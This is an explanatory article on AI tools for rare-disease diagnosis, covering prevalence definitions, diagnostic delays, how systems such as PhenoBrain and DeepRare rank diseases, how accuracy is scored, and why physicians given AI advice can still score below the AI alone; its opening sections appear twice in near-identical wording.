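# AI and physicians in rare-disease diagnosis, and why physicians working with AI can score below AI alone

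## Rare diseases and how diagnostic accuracy is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems for rare-disease diagnosis take a description of a patient and list the diseases that could explain it, starting with the most likely. Some compare the patient's signs and symptoms with a database of diseases. Others are large language models, programs trained on large amounts of text, which read the medical record as written. Since 2025, several research groups have tested these systems against physicians on patients whose diagnosis the researchers already knew. Some also gave physicians the AI's answer and let them respond to it. In several of these studies, physicians did better with the AI's answer than without it, but still did worse than the AI alone. This seems odd at first, because they could have copied the AI's answer.

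### What counts as a rare disease

A rare disease is one whose prevalence, the share of a population that has it at a given moment, is below a legal threshold. The European Union's 1999 regulation on medicines for rare diseases set the threshold at 5 in 10,000 people, or 1 in 2,000. In the United States, a disease is rare if fewer than 200,000 people in the country have it. That was equivalent to 86 per 100,000 when Congress passed the rule in 1983 (Nguengang Wakap, Lambert and colleagues, 2019, *Estimating cumulative point prevalence of rare diseases*), and the equivalent share has shrunk as the population has grown. China keeps a national list of rare diseases. *Operational description of rare diseases* (Wang, Whiting and colleagues, 2024) gives an international expert panel's definition, which sets the threshold at 1 in 2,000 people within any region defined by the World Health Organization.

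Counts of rare diseases differ more than the thresholds do. *The Orphanet Nomenclature and Classification of Rare Diseases for Improved Patient Recognition* (Lucano, Lagorce and colleagues, 2026) reports that Orphanet, a reference database run from the French medical research institute INSERM, listed 6,527 in July 2025. *Enfermedades raras* (2025), a resolution by the World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization, gives "more than 7,000", and *Unifying the odyssey*, a review by Ho, Zitnik and colleagues (2026), gives "over 10,000". The counts probably differ partly because they don't all treat the same things as one disease. Orphanet leaves 1,084 subtypes out of its total, and it admits a disease only once the literature describes at least two unrelated patients, or two in one family with a clear genetic cause. Its list also changes, with an average of 123 diseases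 added and 44 retired each year since 2020.

Lucano and colleagues put the number of patients worldwide at 329 to 624 million. *The estimated burden of rare diseases in South Africa using Orphanet* (Malherbe, Odendaal and colleagues, 2026) gives 302 to 486 million, but based on only the 3,728 diseases that had usable prevalence data.

Those patients cluster in a small number of diseases. When Malherbe and colleagues applied the prevalence figures to South Africa's 63 million people, 404 diseases accounted for 98% of the patients. At the other end, 3,135 diseases shared fewer than 12,000 patients, which is under four people per disease in the whole country. (These are projections from mostly international data; nobody counted the patients.)

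Suppose a physician sees a random sample of 50,000 people over a career. For a disease right at the European threshold, the physician would expect to see 25 patients. For a disease that affects one person in a million, the expected number is 0.05, so about 19 in 20 physicians would retire without seeing a case. Roughly 85% of rare diseases are at least that rare. Referral concentrates patients with the few specialists who know the disease, but someone has to suspect the disease before making the referral. Ho and colleagues point out that the early signs, such as developmental delay, are often shared with common conditions.

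### How long diagnosis takes

The usual figure for the wait between first symptoms and a confirmed diagnosis is about five years, an average pulled up by some very long waits. Faye, Crocione and colleagues (2024), in *Time to diagnosis and determinants of diagnostic delays*, surveyed 6,507 people in 41 European countries and found a mean of 4.7 years but a median of only about nine months. A quarter waited more than five years. On average, patients had their first medical contact five months after symptoms began, then waited another 4.3 years for a diagnosis. Seventy-three percent reported at least one misdiagnosis, which in this survey included having symptoms dismissed or attributed to psychological causes. The survey did not include people who were still undiagnosed.

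De Oliveira, Broch and colleagues (2026), in *Rare diseases in Brazil*, found a mean wait for diagnosis of 6.2 years and a median of 2.9 among 5,984 patients of specialist centres. They left out anyone diagnosed at or before the first symptom, which removes the shortest waits and must account for some of the higher median. The wait depended heavily on the disease, averaging two years for achondroplasia, a form of short stature usually visible at birth, and more than sixteen for hereditary angioedema, whose attacks of swelling resemble an allergy. De Oliveira and colleagues also collected means from other countries, including 4.3 years in China, 5.6 in the United Kingdom and 7.6 in the United States. These figures were produced by different methods, so they can't be used to rank the countries.

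A diagnostic AI could shorten the time before anyone thinks of the right disease, but it would help much less with delays from slow referrals or genetic tests that the local hospital cannot order.

### From a patient's record to a ranked list

The older of the two technical approaches first converts the patient's record into phenotype terms, which are standard codes for signs and symptoms from the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO). The code for a seizure, for example, is HP:0001250. A program then compares the patient's codes with those listed for each disease and ranks the diseases by how well they match. Because the HPO groups specific terms under general ones, the program can count a partial match when the record mentions a seizure and the database entry lists a particular kind of seizure.

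Mao, Huang and colleagues (2025) built PhenoBrain for Chinese hospital records and describe it in *A phenotype-based AI pipeline outperforms human experts in differentially diagnosing rare diseases*. One component picks out medical expressions from the text, and a neural network matches each one to the HPO entry closest in meaning. Several ranking methods then compare the resulting terms with the entries for 9,260 diseases, pooled from three databases, and a final step combines their rankings. Unlike PhenoBrain, the older open-source program Exomiser also uses genetic data. It filters the patient's DNA variants down to those that are rare and likely to damage a gene, then ranks the genes partly by how well the patient's HPO terms fit the diseases linked to each.

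Coding loses information. Five physicians coded 86 records by hand, and PhenoBrain's extractor found 82% of their terms. The correct disease had a median rank of 3.5 with the extractor's terms and 2 with the physicians' terms. Some of the missing terms were never stated in the records. Damage to both the upper and the lower motor neurons is a central criterion for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), but a record may contain only the examination findings and nerve tests from which a neurologist would infer it. PhenoBrain could not make that inference and did poorly on all five ALS cases. Mao and colleagues calculate that if the terms for upper and lower motor neuron damage had been included, PhenoBrain would have ranked ALS among its first three diseases in three of the five cases.

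The databases have gaps too. Mao and colleagues counted 441 diseases whose listed phenotype terms are identical to those of another disease, so matching on those terms cannot tell them apart. They also counted nearly 2,000 diseases with fewer than five terms.

The second route skips the coding and gives a language model the full text, including the order of events, the negative findings and the laboratory values. The model then lists possible diseases. Ilić and Sarajlija (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis of Pediatric Rare Diseases*, see this as an advantage when records are incomplete or follow no standard format, as is the case with most records. They also warn that such models can produce fluent but false statements and may favour diseases with a large literature. The two routes can be combined by having a language model translate notes into HPO terms for a matching program.

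Full text may not always be better than terms. Mao and colleagues gave the June 2023 version of GPT-4 the same 75 cases in both forms. It placed the correct disease among its first three in 51% of cases from the full record and 59% from the terms. An earlier study that they cite found the reverse. I would put little weight on either result, because the gap in the 75 cases could be chance, physicians had already done some of the diagnostic work by choosing the terms by hand, and the model is several generations old.

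## Rare diseases and how diagnostic accuracy is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems for rare-disease diagnosis take a description of a patient and return a list of possible diseases, with the most likely first. Some compare the patient's signs and symptoms with a database of diseases. Others are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and can process medical records as written. Since 2025, several research groups have tested such systems against physicians on patients whose diagnoses the researchers already knew. Some also showed physicians the AI's answer before they gave their own. In several of these studies, physicians did better with the AI's answer than without it but still did worse than the AI alone, even though they could have copied its answer.

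### What counts as a rare disease

A rare disease is one whose prevalence, the share of a population that has it at a given moment, is below a legal threshold. The European Union set the threshold at 1 in 2,000 people in its 1999 regulation on medicines for rare diseases. The United States instead defines a disease as rare if it affects fewer than 200,000 people in the country. That was equivalent to 86 per 100,000 when Congress passed the rule in 1983, according to *Estimating cumulative point prevalence of rare diseases* (Nguengang Wakap, Lambert and colleagues, 2019), and the share has fallen since as the population has grown. China keeps a national list of rare diseases. *Operational description of rare diseases* (Wang, Whiting and colleagues, 2024) gives an international expert panel's definition, which uses a threshold of 1 in 2,000 within any World Health Organization region.

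Counts of rare diseases also differ. *The Orphanet Nomenclature and Classification of Rare Diseases for Improved Patient Recognition* (Lucano, Lagorce and colleagues, 2026) reports that Orphanet, a reference database maintained by the French medical research institute INSERM, listed 6,527 in July 2025. *Enfermedades raras* (2025), a resolution by the World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization, gives a figure of more than 7,000, and *Unifying the odyssey*, a review by Ho, Zitnik and colleagues (2026), gives over 10,000. The counts probably differ partly because they define a single disease differently. Orphanet excludes 1,084 subtypes from its total and adds a disease only after the literature describes at least two unrelated patients, or two in one family with a clear genetic cause. It has also added an average of 123 diseases and retired 44 each year since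 2020.

Lucano and colleagues estimate that 329 to 624 million people worldwide have a rare disease. *The estimated burden of rare diseases in South Africa using Orphanet* (Malherbe, Odendaal and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 302 to 486 million, but includes only the 3,728 diseases with usable prevalence data.

Those patients cluster in a small number of diseases. When Malherbe and colleagues applied the prevalence figures to South Africa's 63 million people, 404 diseases accounted for 98% of the patients. At the other end, 3,135 diseases shared fewer than 12,000 patients, which is under four people per disease in the whole country. (These are projections from mostly international data; nobody counted the patients.)

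Suppose a physician meets 50,000 different people over a career, and that they are a random sample of the population. The physician should expect to meet roughly 25 patients with a given disease at the European threshold. For a disease that affects one person in a million, the expected number is 0.05, so about nineteen in twenty physicians would retire without meeting a case. Lucano and colleagues' figures indicate that 85% of rare diseases are rarer than that. Referral changes the odds considerably because it gathers patients with the few specialists who know the disease, but someone has to suspect a rare disease first. Ho and colleagues point out that the signs, such as developmental delay, are often hard to tell from those of common conditions.

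### How long diagnosis takes

The commonly cited wait of about five years between first symptoms and a confirmed rare-disease diagnosis is an average, raised by a minority of very long waits. In *Time to diagnosis and determinants of diagnostic delays*, Faye, Crocione and colleagues (2024) surveyed 6,507 people in 41 European countries and found a mean of 4.7 years but a median of about nine months. A quarter waited more than five years. On average, about five months passed before the first medical contact and 4.3 years after it. Seventy-three percent reported at least one misdiagnosis, which in this survey included having symptoms neglected or attributed to psychological causes. The analysis excludes people who are still waiting for a diagnosis.

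In *Rare diseases in Brazil*, de Oliveira, Broch and colleagues (2026) found a mean time to diagnosis of 6.2 years and a median of 2.9 among 5,984 patients in Brazil. They excluded anyone diagnosed at or before the first symptom, which removes the shortest waits and may partly explain the higher median. The wait varied widely by disease, averaging two years for achondroplasia, a form of short stature that is usually visible at birth, and more than sixteen for hereditary angioedema, whose attacks of swelling resemble an allergy. The researchers also collected means from other countries, including 4.3 years in China, 5.6 in the United Kingdom and 7.6 in the United States. The studies behind these means recruited different patients, so they are a poor basis for ranking countries.

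A diagnostic AI could shorten the part of the wait in which nobody thinks of the right disease. It helps much less with a slow referral or a genetic test that the local hospital cannot order.

### From a patient's record to a ranked list

The older of the two technical routes first converts the patient's record into phenotype terms, which are standard codes for signs and symptoms from a vocabulary called the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO). For example, seizure is HP:0001250 and short stature is HP:0004322. Specific terms sit beneath general ones, so a program can count a partial match when the record mentions a seizure and the database entry lists a particular kind of seizure. The program compares the patient's codes with those listed for each disease and ranks the diseases by how well they match.

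*A phenotype-based AI pipeline outperforms human experts in differentially diagnosing rare diseases* (Mao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes PhenoBrain, a system built for Chinese hospital records. One component extracts medical expressions from the text, and a neural network matches each expression to the HPO term closest in meaning. Ranking methods then compare these terms with the entries for 9,260 diseases, pooled from three databases, and a final step combines several rankings into one. PhenoBrain doesn't use genetic data, whereas Exomiser, an older open-source program, filters the patient's DNA variants down to those that are rare and likely to damage a gene. It then ranks the genes partly by how well the patient's HPO terms fit the diseases linked to each gene.

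Coding a patient's record as a list of terms loses information. PhenoBrain's extractor found 82% of the terms that five physicians had coded by hand from the same records. The correct disease had a median rank of 3.5 with the extractor's terms and 2 with the physicians' terms. Some of the missing terms were never stated in the records. Damage to both the upper and the lower motor neurons is a central criterion for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), but a record may contain only the examination findings and nerve tests from which a neurologist would infer it. PhenoBrain could not make this inference and did poorly on all five ALS cases. Mao and colleagues report that if the terms for upper and lower motor neuron damage had been included, PhenoBrain would have ranked ALS among its first three diseases in three of the five cases.

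The databases also have gaps. Mao and colleagues counted 441 diseases listed with exactly the same phenotype terms as another disease, so matching on those terms cannot tell them apart. They also found nearly 2,000 diseases with fewer than five terms.

The second route skips the coding: a language model receives the full text, including the order of events, negative findings and laboratory values, and lists possible diseases. Ilić and Sarajlija (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis of Pediatric Rare Diseases*, see the advantage in records that are incomplete or follow no standard format, which are common in everyday practice. They also warn that such models can produce fluent but false statements and may favour well-documented diseases. The two routes can also be combined by using a language model to translate notes into HPO terms for a matching program.

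Full text may not always be better. Mao and colleagues gave the June 2023 version of GPT-4 the same 75 cases in both forms. It placed the correct disease among its first three answers in 51% of cases when given the full record and 59% when given the terms. An earlier study they cite found the opposite. The 75-case comparison is weak evidence because the gap could be due to chance, physicians had done some of the diagnostic work by choosing the terms by hand, and the model is several generations old.

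### Scoring a list

Whichever route produces it, the output is a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of diseases that could explain a patient's findings. Researchers mark it against the reference diagnosis, the confirmed diagnosis against which they score every answer in a study. The commonest score is top-k recall: the share of cases in which the reference diagnosis is among the first k answers. Top-1 counts the first answer only. If $r_i$ is the position of the reference diagnosis in the list for case $i$, and there are $N$ cases, then

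$$\text{top-}k\text{ recall} = \frac{\text{number of cases with } r_i \le k}{N}$$

Here are three invented cases.

| Reference diagnosis | The AI's list, in order | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Fabry disease | Fabry disease, AL amyloidosis, hereditary sensory neuropathy | 1 |
| Marfan syndrome | homocystinuria, Marfan syndrome, Loeys-Dietz syndrome | 2 |
| Hereditary angioedema | acute intermittent porphyria, familial Mediterranean fever, systemic mastocytosis, acquired angioedema, hereditary angioedema | 5 |

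The first answer is correct in one of the three cases, so top-1 recall is 33%. The reference diagnosis is among the first three answers in two cases, so top-3 recall is 67%. It is among the first five in all three cases, so top-5 recall is 100%.

The measure doesn't penalise wrong entries, so it favours long lists. A program can always fill ten places, but the physicians in Mao and colleagues' study named fewer than three diseases per case on average, so a comparison at top-10 favours the program. The measure also gives no credit for a near miss. If the correct diagnosis is Marfan syndrome, a first guess of homocystinuria, which closely resembles it, scores zero at top-1, the same as an absurd guess. Someone also has to decide what counts as a match, and nearly three quarters of the diseases in Orphanet have at least one other English name. Chance affects the score too. In a test of 75 cases,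 a recall of 60% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 49% to 71%. Finally, a score can mislead if the test cases were in the model's training data (contamination) or if the mix of diseases is unlike that of a real clinic.

### Four things a study can score

An unaided physician answers without the AI. Some studies let this physician use books or a search engine and others don't. This can change the score, so researchers have to state what they allowed. "AI alone" means the AI's answer, unchanged by a physician. An assisted physician sees the AI's output and gives the final answer. Researchers also call this physician and the AI a physician-AI team.

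Merging by rule uses a fixed formula to combine the physician's answers with the AI's, so no person decides which to believe. Papers sometimes describe both this and assistance as collaboration. In the Marfan case above, suppose the physician's own list was Marfan syndrome, then Loeys-Dietz syndrome. One simple rule gives each disease one point for a first place, half a point for a second and a third of a point for a third, then adds the points from both lists. Marfan syndrome gets 1.5 points, homocystinuria 1 and Loeys-Dietz syndrome 0.83, so the merged list has the right disease on top. An assisted physician with the same two lists might have kept Marfan syndrome, or might have switched to homocystinuria because the AI put it first. The formula's score therefore doesn't measure what physicians would do after seeing the AI's list.

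Whether AI helps physicians is a separate question from whether physicians with AI outperform AI alone. Suppose that on 100 cases, unaided physicians get 40 right, the AI alone gets 70, and physicians with AI get 60. The AI helped the physicians, who got 20 more cases right with it, but they still got 10 fewer right than the AI alone. A study that leaves out the AI-alone score can show that AI helps physicians, but not whether physicians with AI outperform it.

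Complementarity means that a team scores higher than both the physician alone and the AI alone. This requires the physician and the AI to make some of their mistakes on different cases. If the unaided physicians were right on 10 of the 30 cases that the AI missed, a team that always followed whichever was right would get 80 cases right. The team that got 60 must have been wrong on at least 10 cases where the AI was right, and on more than 10 if it also got right some of the cases the AI missed.

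Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring correct advice. One cause is anchoring, or staying too close to the first diagnosis considered. A physician who anchors on their own diagnosis may never seriously consider the AI's. Physicians can also anchor on the AI's diagnosis.

Automation bias is the opposite error, in which a physician accepts a machine's wrong advice or misses something because the machine did not flag it. Researchers have studied it by deliberately giving physicians wrong advice. Automation bias can make a physician with AI score lower than an unaided physician, but it cannot by itself make the team score lower than the AI alone. A physician who copies every answer scores the same as the AI, so the team can score lower only if the physician rejects some of the AI's correct answers.

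A physician's ability to reject the right AI suggestions depends partly on calibration, which is how well stated confidence matches actual accuracy. If a physician or AI is well calibrated, about 80% of the diagnoses they give with 80% confidence are correct. When the physician and the AI disagree, their confidence levels are often the only guide to which of them to believe, so a physician who is 90% sure but right only half the time will overrule the AI too often.

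## PhenoBrain and 50 specialists: two lists merged by rule

In January 2025, Mao and colleagues reported in *npj Digital Medicine* a test of PhenoBrain against 50 specialist physicians. None of the physicians saw PhenoBrain's answers. The researchers used a formula to merge the physicians' lists of diagnoses with PhenoBrain's, and the merged lists scored higher than either the physicians or PhenoBrain alone. This is evidence that the physicians and the program made different mistakes.

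### How PhenoBrain ranks diseases

Once PhenoBrain has a patient's HPO terms, four methods each rank the candidate diseases. One adds up the terms that the patient and the disease have in common, with more weight on terms that few diseases share. The weight of a term $t$ is

$$IC(t) = -\log P(t)$$

where $P(t)$ is the fraction of diseases in the database that list the term. With natural logarithms, a term that one disease in ten lists has a weight of 2.3, and a term that one in a thousand lists has a weight of 6.9. An unusual sign therefore counts for about three times as much as a common one.

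Another method estimates how probable the patient's terms would be if the patient had a given disease. If 80% of people with the disease have seizures and 10% have hearing loss, the disease scores 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for a patient with both. Multiplying assumes that the signs occur independently among people with the same disease. The method also treats all diseases as equally likely at the start, so a disease that affects one person in 2,000 gets no advantage over one that affects one in a million.

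The other two methods are machine-learning classifiers, which normally need many example patients per disease. No public collection of patients covers all rare diseases, so Mao and colleagues trained the classifiers on the database, treating each disease's entry as a patient. They made more artificial patients by blending two entries or replacing some terms with more general or unrelated ones.

PhenoBrain then combines the four rankings. For each disease, it calculates how likely random rankings would be to place it as high as the four methods did, and it puts the diseases least likely to rank that high by chance at the top. The combined ranking placed the correct disease in the top three in 48% of 873 public cases, compared with 47% for the probability method alone and 42% for the best of twelve older methods. Combining the four probably added so little because they all use the same terms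 and the same database, so they tend to fail on the same patients.

### The test against specialists

The 75 test cases came from patients admitted to Peking Union Medical College Hospital in Beijing with one of 16 rare diseases, 15 from each of five departments. The researchers removed disease names and genetic findings from the records and used the final diagnosis at discharge as the reference diagnosis.

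Ten physicians from each specialty took part, drawn from 23 large Chinese hospitals. The senior half averaged 16 years' experience and the junior half 9.6 years. Each physician diagnosed six cases from their own specialty, and each case received four independent answers. The physicians answered first from their own knowledge and then again with outside help, such as online resources, medical literature or the records of similar patients. Mao and colleagues call this second condition "with assistance", but it did not include help from PhenoBrain.

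Unaided physicians had a top-1 recall of 40.7% without references and 44.7% with them, while PhenoBrain had 49.3%. Top-3 recall was 51.1% for physicians with references and 61.3% for PhenoBrain. Senior physicians did not do significantly better than junior ones.

The averages hide large differences between departments:

| Department | Physicians, no references (top-1) | Physicians with references (top-1) | PhenoBrain (top-1) |
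|---|---|---|---|
| Paediatrics | 53.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Neurology | 53.3% | 55.0% | 60.0% |
| Nephrology | 11.7% | 15.0% | 53.3% |
| Cardiology | 53.3% | 53.3% | 20.0% |
| Haematology | 31.7% | 38.3% | 40.0% |
| All five | 40.7% | 44.7% | 49.3% |

PhenoBrain's overall lead at top-1 depends on nephrology, where the diseases were Alport syndrome, Fabry disease and Gitelman syndrome. Without nephrology, physicians with references lead by 52% to 48%, and PhenoBrain's top-3 lead shrinks from ten points to six or seven.

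In cardiology, PhenoBrain put the correct disease first in only three of 15 cases. One possible reason is that the physicians could see figures and tables from medical tests, which PhenoBrain cannot process. But GPT-4 matched the physicians' 53.3% in cardiology when given the text of the same records, and fell to 26.7% when given only the HPO terms. This suggests that much of the useful information was in the text and was lost when the records were converted to HPO terms, though with 15 cases the difference is only four patients. Similarly, in haematology, PhenoBrain had trouble using the blood test results that point to paroxysmal nocturnal haemoglobinuria, a disease in which red blood cells break down.

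### What favoured PhenoBrain

Physicians extracted the HPO terms for the 75 cases by hand, so the test measured only PhenoBrain's ranking. When PhenoBrain both extracted the terms and ranked the diseases for 988 other records from the same hospital, its top-3 recall was 46.8%. Those records covered 73 diseases, so the lower score may also reflect a harder mix of cases.

For the main comparison, Mao and colleagues also restricted PhenoBrain's candidates to diseases that the patient's department would typically admit. They considered this fair, with some justification, since the physicians also knew which department each case came from. When PhenoBrain had to choose among all 9,260 diseases instead, its top-3 recall fell only slightly, to 58.7%, still above the physicians' 51.1%. Its top-1 recall was 45.3%, about the same as the 44.7% of physicians with references.

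Even the full list contains only rare diseases. Every patient in the test had one, so the test did not require PhenoBrain to distinguish rare diseases from common illnesses. In a clinic, a physician usually has to do that first.

The top-10 comparison is the least fair because the physicians' lists were so short. PhenoBrain scored 81.3% with the department restriction, while physicians with references scored 52.4%, barely above their top-3 score. The short lists also affect the paper's main significance test, which gives a p value below 0.0001 for PhenoBrain's advantage. The test compares how high the correct disease ranked in each list, so stopping early counts against physicians. The 95% confidence intervals for top-3 recall overlap, at 50.7% to 72.0% for PhenoBrain and 42.8% to 59.4% for physicians with references.

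In the study, PhenoBrain was about as good as specialists who could consult references at ranking the correct disease first, and probably better at including it in a short list.

### Merging the lists

Mao and colleagues then simulated a collaboration by merging PhenoBrain's department-restricted ranking with the answers physicians gave with the help of references. They used the same kind of formula that combines PhenoBrain's four internal methods. Top-1 recall rose to 67.7% and top-3 recall to 76.8%.

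For two lists, the formula is short. Divide a disease's position in each list by the number of candidates, and call the smaller fraction $r_1$ and the larger $r_2$. The score is

$$Z = 2r_1r_2 - r_1^2$$

$Z$ is the probability that, of two random rankings, one would place the disease at $r_1$ or better and the other at $r_2$ or better. A low $Z$ means that chance is a poor explanation for the disease's high positions, so the disease with the lowest $Z$ goes first.

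Suppose a patient has Fabry disease and there are 100 candidate diseases. The physician ranks Alport syndrome first and Fabry disease second. PhenoBrain ranks cystinosis first, another inherited disease that can damage the kidneys. Suppose also that the formula treats any disease the physician left out as if the physician had ranked it 50th.

| Disease | Physician's position | PhenoBrain's position | Z |
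|---|---|---|---|
| Fabry disease | 2 | 2 | 0.0004 |
| Alport syndrome | 1 | 30 | 0.0059 |
| Cystinosis | left out (50) | 1 | 0.0099 |

Fabry disease ranks first in the merged list, although neither the physician nor PhenoBrain ranked it first. Their lists had different wrong diseases at the top, but both included Fabry disease as a plausible diagnosis. If both lists had put Alport syndrome first, merging them would have kept the mistake.

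Merging can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Suppose a patient has Fabry disease, and PhenoBrain ranks it first and Alport syndrome eighth, while the physician names only Alport syndrome. Alport syndrome then scores 0.0015 and Fabry disease 0.0099, so the merged list wrongly ranks Alport syndrome higher. Merging improves average accuracy only if it corrects more cases than it gets wrong in this way.

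Merging the two lists raised top-1 recall to 67.7% in the 75 cases. Mao and colleagues attribute the gain to physicians and PhenoBrain being good at different categories of rare disease, and the gap between cardiology and nephrology supports this. But differences between departments account for only part of the gain. Using the physicians' answers in cardiology and PhenoBrain's everywhere else would give a top-1 recall of only 56%, even though that rule benefits from knowing the results in advance. The rest of the gain must come from physicians and PhenoBrain making different mistakes within the same department.

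Two missing details make the size of the gain hard to interpret. The article does not explain what position the formula gives to diseases that a physician left out, which matters a great deal because most physicians named two or three. It also does not specify whether each physician's list was merged with PhenoBrain's separately or all four lists for a case were merged with it at once. If all four were merged at once, some of the improvement came from pooling the physicians' lists rather than from AI.

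No physician made any of these merged decisions, so the 76.8% should not be quoted as the accuracy of physicians who use PhenoBrain.

### A larger test of merging, mostly outside rare disease

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) tested merging on a much larger scale in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*. They used 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where physicians submit and solve cases, and 40,762 lists of diagnoses that physicians had already entered there. About 59% of the physicians were still in training. Five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each listed five diagnoses for the same cases.

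The researchers first matched every answer to a standard medical code, so that two names for one disease counted as the same diagnosis. They then gave each answer points by rank, as in the Marfan example earlier (one for first place, half for second and so on), and multiplied those points by the contributor's weight. Each model had its own weight, but all physicians shared one because many had solved only a few cases. The researchers set the weights on a fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest. A correct answer raised a contributor's weight more when the others had missed it.

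Suppose a model has a weight of 1.5 and a physician a weight of 1. The model's first choice gets 1.5 points. If the physician's first choice is the model's second, that diagnosis gets 1 + 0.75 = 1.75 points and wins. The physician can therefore overturn the model's first choice, but only with a diagnosis that is also high on the model's list.

Adding one physician improved every model, even though four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician, because physicians named some of the diagnoses that the models missed. Depending on the model, the correct diagnosis was absent from its list in 34% to 54% of cases, and an individual physician named it in 30% to 38% of those. For the best model, one physician could therefore correct complete misses in at most roughly 10% of all cases. Physicians left out the correct diagnosis in 49% of cases, and the models named it in 31% to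 51% of those. Some of the physicians' misses reflect short lists, since they could enter just one diagnosis. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they were also less likely to agree on a first choice than they were overall, so wrong answers tended not to accumulate points.

Adding a physician helped the best model least. The five models date from 2024 or earlier, and a stronger model would probably gain less from a physician. Zöller and colleagues acknowledge that the platform's editors may have excluded very difficult or rare cases, so the gain may not be the same size for rare diseases.

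These groups were also simulated. The physicians had entered their answers without seeing a model's, although the Max Planck Society's press release about the study, *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, quotes Zöller on the potential of "cooperation between humans and AI models".

### Counting a case as solved if either side is right

In a study published in *Pediatric Investigation* in March 2026, Launes, Esteller-Cucala and colleagues at Hospital Sant Joan de Déu in Barcelona compared four language models with 78 paediatric clinicians on 50 real paediatric cases, half of them rare diseases. They also prepared versions of 20 of the cases with more clinical information, making 70 scenarios in total. According to Contemporary Pediatrics' *AI tools enhance pediatric diagnostic accuracy* (2026), top-1 accuracy was 60% for OpenAI's o1-preview, 59% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet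 and 48.2% for the clinicians. On rare diseases, o1-preview had the highest top-1 accuracy of the models, at 50%.

With the extra information, o1-preview and the clinicians together had an even higher "union accuracy" of 94.3%. A union normally counts a case as solved if either side gave the correct diagnosis. Unlike the formulas above, which produce one ranked list without the reference diagnosis, a union score uses that diagnosis to decide which side to credit. It is therefore the most a team could achieve by always choosing correctly between the two.

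Contemporary Pediatrics nevertheless presents the 94.3% as the accuracy of AI used "in conjunction with human expertise". It also reports that the union score was 10% higher than the clinicians' own accuracy, which would put the clinicians at around 85%. Their top-1 score was only 48.2%, so the two figures are probably based on different measures. The extra information may explain some of the difference, and more lenient scoring the rest. The 94.3% cannot be compared with the 60% that o1-preview scored alone.

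### Merging compared with advice

None of these three studies compared merging with giving people the AI's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison using ten existing datasets, none of them on rare diseases. Four were medical, covering skin lesions and colonoscopy, and the others included fake videos and online reviews. The paper's merging rule starts with independent judgments from one person and the AI. If they agree, their shared judgment is the answer. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

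The rule was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. Its main advantage came when the AI was right and the first person was wrong. In those cases, people who received the AI's advice switched to its answer 34% of the time, while an independent second person sided with the AI 71% of the time. The rule was worse at stopping the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong and disagreed with the first person, the second person rejected its answer 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people with advice. But the AI was right in 77% of cases, so the rule gained more correct answers than it lost.

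Some of this advantage may come from consulting another person, which the rule required in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. The rule did not always beat the AI alone, but Berger and colleagues report that it narrowed the gap where people with advice scored below the AI. The rule would also need changes for rare diseases, because these tasks were choices such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous. With thousands of possible diagnoses, the second physician might well name a third disease and leave the tie unbroken.

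## DeepRare and five rare-disease specialists

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) built DeepRare at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the city's Xinhua Hospital. *An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, describes the system. On 163 cases from the hospital, DeepRare scored higher than five experienced rare-disease physicians. The physicians and DeepRare worked from the same short lists of HPO terms, whereas the specialists in the PhenoBrain study read full records.

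### How DeepRare works

DeepRare is an agentic system, meaning that a language model works through a task in steps and calls other programs as needed. The central model, DeepSeek-V3 by default, starts an empty file of notes for each patient and adds evidence to it.

DeepRare accepts free text, HPO terms, a file of the patient's DNA variants, or any combination of these. It converts free text into HPO terms much as PhenoBrain does, but uses a language model to pick out the findings. It drops any finding that has no closely matching HPO term.

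DeepRare then searches the web, medical literature and databases such as Orphanet for evidence, and a smaller language model summarises the pages. It also searches a bank of 67,795 earlier cases for patients with similar terms. PhenoBrain, PubCaseFinder (which matches patients to published case reports) and a language model given only the terms each suggest five diseases. If there is genetic data, Exomiser ranks the variants.

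The central model uses all this to draft a list of five diseases. It looks up each disease and checks whether it fits the patient. If it rejects all five, it goes back to the start and retrieves more pages. Otherwise, it writes the final ranking, with a short explanation and references for each disease. A last check removes web links that don't open.

Zhao and colleagues give the example of a newborn with low muscle tone, feeding difficulties, brain swelling and high blood ammonia. The language model suggested ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC) deficiency, PhenoBrain suggested argininosuccinic aciduria, and the case bank returned a similar case of propionic acidaemia. DeepRare's final list included all three diseases, with OTC deficiency first. It left out the correct diagnosis, CPS1 deficiency, a disorder of ammonia disposal closely related to OTC deficiency. A urine test for orotic acid often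 distinguishes the two, but the input didn't include a result.

DeepRare's extra steps raised the average top-1 recall of its central model, DeepSeek-V3, from 27% to 57% across seven public datasets. Some of that gain comes from close matches in the case bank. On one set of 40 cases, adding only the case search raised GPT-4o from 2.5% to 62.5%. Zhao and colleagues had removed identical cases from the bank but acknowledge that very similar ones remained. This resembles contamination, except that the model looks up the cases instead of having trained on them.

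### The comparison on 163 cases

The researchers began with 200 cases from Xinhua Hospital's test set. Physicians judged that the outpatient notes for 37 had too little information, which left 163. The five physicians who took part each had at least ten years' experience with rare diseases. They could use search engines and reference works but no AI, and they listed five diagnoses per case, or fewer if they were confident.

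| | Physicians (average) | DeepRare |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 recall | 54.6% | 64.4% |
| Top-5 recall | 65.6% | 78.5% |

Zhao and colleagues call DeepRare the first computational model to surpass expert physicians at this task, although Mao and colleagues had already made much the same claim for PhenoBrain.

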